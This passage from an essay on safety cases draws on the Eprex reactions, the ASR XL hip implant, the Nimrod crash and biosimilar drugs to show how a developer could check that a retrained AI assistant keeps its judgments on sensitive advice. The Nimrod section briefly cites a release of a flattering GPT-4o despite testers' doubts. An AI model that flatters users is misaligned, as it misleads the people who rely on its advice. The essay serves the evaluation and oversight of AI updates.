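Scientists still disagree about the cause. Researchers at Johnson & Johnson argued that the polysorbate had drawn chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and that these chemicals provoked the immune system. Other researchers suspected that the hormone was less stable in the new mixture, so that its molecules clumped together or gathered in tiny droplets of polysorbate, which might also provoke a reaction. Poor refrigeration may have contributed, as may injection under the skin, which was linked to nearly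 all the cases. The company switched to coated stoppers, regulators restricted injections under the skin for kidney patients, and hospitals handled the drug more carefully. Bennett and colleagues reported that the rate fell by 83% after the measures on storage, handling and injection. Because several changes came close together, we can't tell from the fall which explanation is right.

Whatever the cause, the extension premise was false, because agreement on the measured properties did not carry over to the one that hurt patients. If the stopper theory is correct, neither the stopper nor the polysorbate was dangerous alone, and testing each in its old surroundings would have revealed no danger. An assistant can have the same kind of problem if one team tests a retrained model with the old instructions while another tests new instructions with the old model. Eprex is also a reason not to relax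 standards for well-meant updates, since the company changed the drug to make it safer.

The comparison is limited because the immune system can react strongly to a tiny chemical difference, and nothing about Eprex suggests that language models are equally sensitive. Evidence for that has to come from experiments on the models.

### The 95 ancestors of a hip implant

In the United States, many medical devices reach the market by a route called 510(k). The maker has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, not that it is safe. That earlier device may have been cleared in the same way, and so may the one before it. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). They started from DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which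 a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, and found 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades.

According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency had already accepted a related cup system as substantially equivalent in August 2005. In September 2008, the Australian registry of joint replacements reported that an unusually large number of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% needed one within five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and everywhere else in 2010.

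The regulator's argument depended on the repetition premise, which left it open to bio-creep, the build-up of small losses. But Ardaugh and colleagues did not measure how much safety was lost at each link, so their history doesn't prove that bio-creep affected the ASR XL.

They identify two other weaknesses that could have been enough to make the argument fail. Many of the earlier devices had never been assessed for safety, so even a perfect chain of equivalence would only have preserved an unknown level of safety. A maker could also claim equivalence to parts of different devices, which leaves open how the parts perform together. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) adds that even a device its maker had voluntarily recalled could serve as the standard for a new one.

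The company should avoid piecing its evidence together in this way. If it compared the tax update with the version before it on questions about money, and the next update with the tax update on questions about health, both comparisons could be sound, but nobody would have checked how the second update changed judgments about money. Comparing the latest version with the original on all kinds of question would include that check.

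Unlike the reaction to Eprex, the fault in the hip was common enough for an ordinary trial to find. If 13% of patients with the new hip needed another operation within five years, compared with about 3% with other hips, a trial with 120 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, also think a clinical trial might have caught the problem. The high rate was visible in the Australian data after nine months, so a trial might not have had to delay a useful product for five years.

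The registries worked because they recorded what happened to patients and compared the ASR XL with other hips in use, not with the device it was supposed to resemble. AI developers have no such registry. A patient whose hip fails goes back to a surgeon, but a user who signs away her house after bad advice may never connect the loss with a change in the assistant. Six months after users seek advice on serious matters, a developer could ask a random sample of them what they did and how it turned out. Their answers would be incomplete but might reveal harm that comparisons of verdicts were not designed to find.

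### An aircraft that was thought to be safe anyway

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage, most likely after overflowing while the aircraft refuelled in flight. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

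A Ministry of Defence team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review, the people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they saw their task as documenting something they already knew. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists some of the resulting errors.

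| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment to detect and suppress fire protected the area where this fire began | The area had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout flights |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was partly in poor condition |
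| Leaks from a fuel coupling occurred once in a million flying hours | Leaks were far more common, at about one a fortnight in operational aircraft by 2006 |

BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later classed it as tolerable, and QinetiQ approved the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

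This argument failed in several places. The writers missed important hazards, relied on descriptions that did not match the aircraft, and accepted a risk that they had not properly assessed. All these errors stemmed from an inference that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Those years provided some evidence, but the aircraft had changed over that time, and the air force was using it more intensively than before. Following Littlewood's advice to count only failure-free operation since the last repair would have shortened the record considerably.

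More important, the assumption discouraged people from looking for evidence against it. Much of that evidence was available from ground crews, who knew about the leaks, and aircrews, who knew when the hot-air pipe was in use, but the writers did not involve them. The main difference from Eprex is that nobody there could have known about the reaction beforehand. The case is closer to OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. A team that thinks "it was only tax training" can likewise fill in evidence for all six premises without seriously asking whether any is false.

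### Looking for challenges from the start

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His Nimrod review recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. It also recommended that they be short, written within the armed forces instead of by contractors, and based on the knowledge of the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave warned that goal structuring notation can become self-fulfilling, because the writers start with the claim that the system is safe and then look for boxes to put beneath it.

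The review found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This judgment is about a hypothetical document, but it is convincing evidence that the writers could have found the risk, since the leaks and the missing fire protection were visible. It is weaker evidence of how often a typical safety case leads to such discoveries.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, by Richard Hawkins of the University of York, proposes a method for avoiding the mistakes made in the Nimrod safety case. It also addresses criticisms by Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has long argued that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In Hawkins's method, the writers search for weaknesses after every step, instead of reviewers doing so once the argument is finished, as is usual.

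They first break the main claim into a few smaller claims about hazards. Before breaking those down further, they write down serious challenges to that level of the argument, decide how to answer them, and carry out the answers. People who didn't work on the finished draft then review it, and after release the operators keep checking whether new evidence undermines the argument.

Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The first draft lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. One challenge is that this list may be incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps shows that it is, because some patients are allergic to the materials. The writers add that hazard. They still can't prove that nothing else is missing, so they give evidence about how they drew up the list and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

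The writers can respond to a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence in the disputed point, demonstrating that operators will do what the argument requires, or arranging to monitor for trouble. For example, someone might challenge the company's sampling premise by arguing that tax advice will bring in users with new kinds of problems. Nobody can refute that before release, but the company could monitor the subjects that users raise and decide in advance how large a shift will require it to compare the two versions again.

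The method would probably have exposed some of the errors in the Nimrod safety case, because it requires someone to ask at each step how a statement could be wrong. But the first people to ask are the writers. A team convinced that its aircraft was safe might have listed only challenges it could easily answer, and an adviser who didn't read the reports would not have added any. The method therefore also needs operators to be involved, as Haddon-Cave recommended, and reviewers skilled at attacking an argument, which the Military Aviation Authority says organisations often overlook. Hawkins has so far demonstrated the method only on the simplified pump and calls for trials on more complex systems. The company would be sensible to adopt it, but shouldn't treat having followed it as further evidence that the assistant's values survived.

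### Why regulators trust biosimilar drugs

An argument from tested to untested uses can also succeed. A *biosimilar* is a close copy of a biological drug, one produced by living cells. Its maker tests it in patients with one or two diseases, and regulators may then approve it for other diseases the original treats, which they call *extrapolation*.

One early example was CT-P13, a copy of infliximab, an antibody that blocks the inflammatory protein TNF. The Korean company Celltrion compared the copy with the original in about 600 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 250 with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. In 2013, European regulators approved the copy for both diseases and for two bowel diseases, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, although Celltrion had not completed a comparative trial in either bowel disease. The regulators relied on the antibodies'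 identical amino acid sequences, laboratory comparisons of their structure and effects, their similar levels in patients' blood, and knowledge of how infliximab works in each disease.

In 2014, Canada's regulator approved CT-P13 for arthritis but not for bowel diseases, because laboratory tests had found a small difference in the sugars attached to it. That difference could weaken the drug's ability to direct immune cells against cells that carry TNF, which might matter in bowel disease even if it made no difference in arthritis. The regulator added the bowel diseases in 2016, after receiving more evidence. In a study published in 2019, Ye and colleagues tested the extrapolation directly in 220 patients with Crohn's disease. After six weeks, 69% of patients on CT-P13 had responded, compared with 74% on the original drug. The difference was within the margin the researchers had set beforehand,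 though that margin was wide, at 20 percentage points.

This argument was much stronger than an argument from anchors because scientists knew several ways in which infliximab might work. The Canadians could therefore name a specific difference and explain why it might matter in one disease and not in another, and further tests could address that concern. A developer can read every parameter of a language model, but nobody can yet tell from the parameters an update changed which moral judgments they affect. If a critic suggests that tax training has altered the assistant's view of family loans, the company cannot answer by explaining the mechanism and has to test family loans.

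Drug makers also try to test a biosimilar in patients in whom a difference from the original would be easy to detect. If the two drugs perform alike in those patients, they will probably perform alike where differences are harder to see. Anchors are clear cases, in which a difference would be hard to detect, so replacing some of them with close calls would bring the company closer to what drug makers do.

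Even then, the analogy is limited, because a biosimilar's protein is meant to be the same as the original, whereas retraining is meant to change the model. Regulators also extrapolate to a short list of known diseases, while an assistant's users can ask about anything.

Regulators don't always extrapolate either. When they approved HX575, a copy of the hormone in Eprex, in 2007, they allowed kidney patients to receive it only through a vein because of the earlier immune reactions. In a later trial of injections under the skin, two patients developed antibodies that neutralised the hormone, and the researchers stopped the trial. An investigation pointed to traces of tungsten left in the syringes during manufacture, which an understanding of how the hormone worked would not have revealed.

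The company could restrict its release in a similar way. It could use the retrained assistant for subjects on which it has thoroughly compared the two versions, and keep the old one for questions about a dependent relative's money until it has compared them there too. This would be harder to enforce than a rule about injections, because a conversation can move from one subject to the other without warning. But the company could then offer better tax advice without claiming to have preserved judgments it had barely tested.
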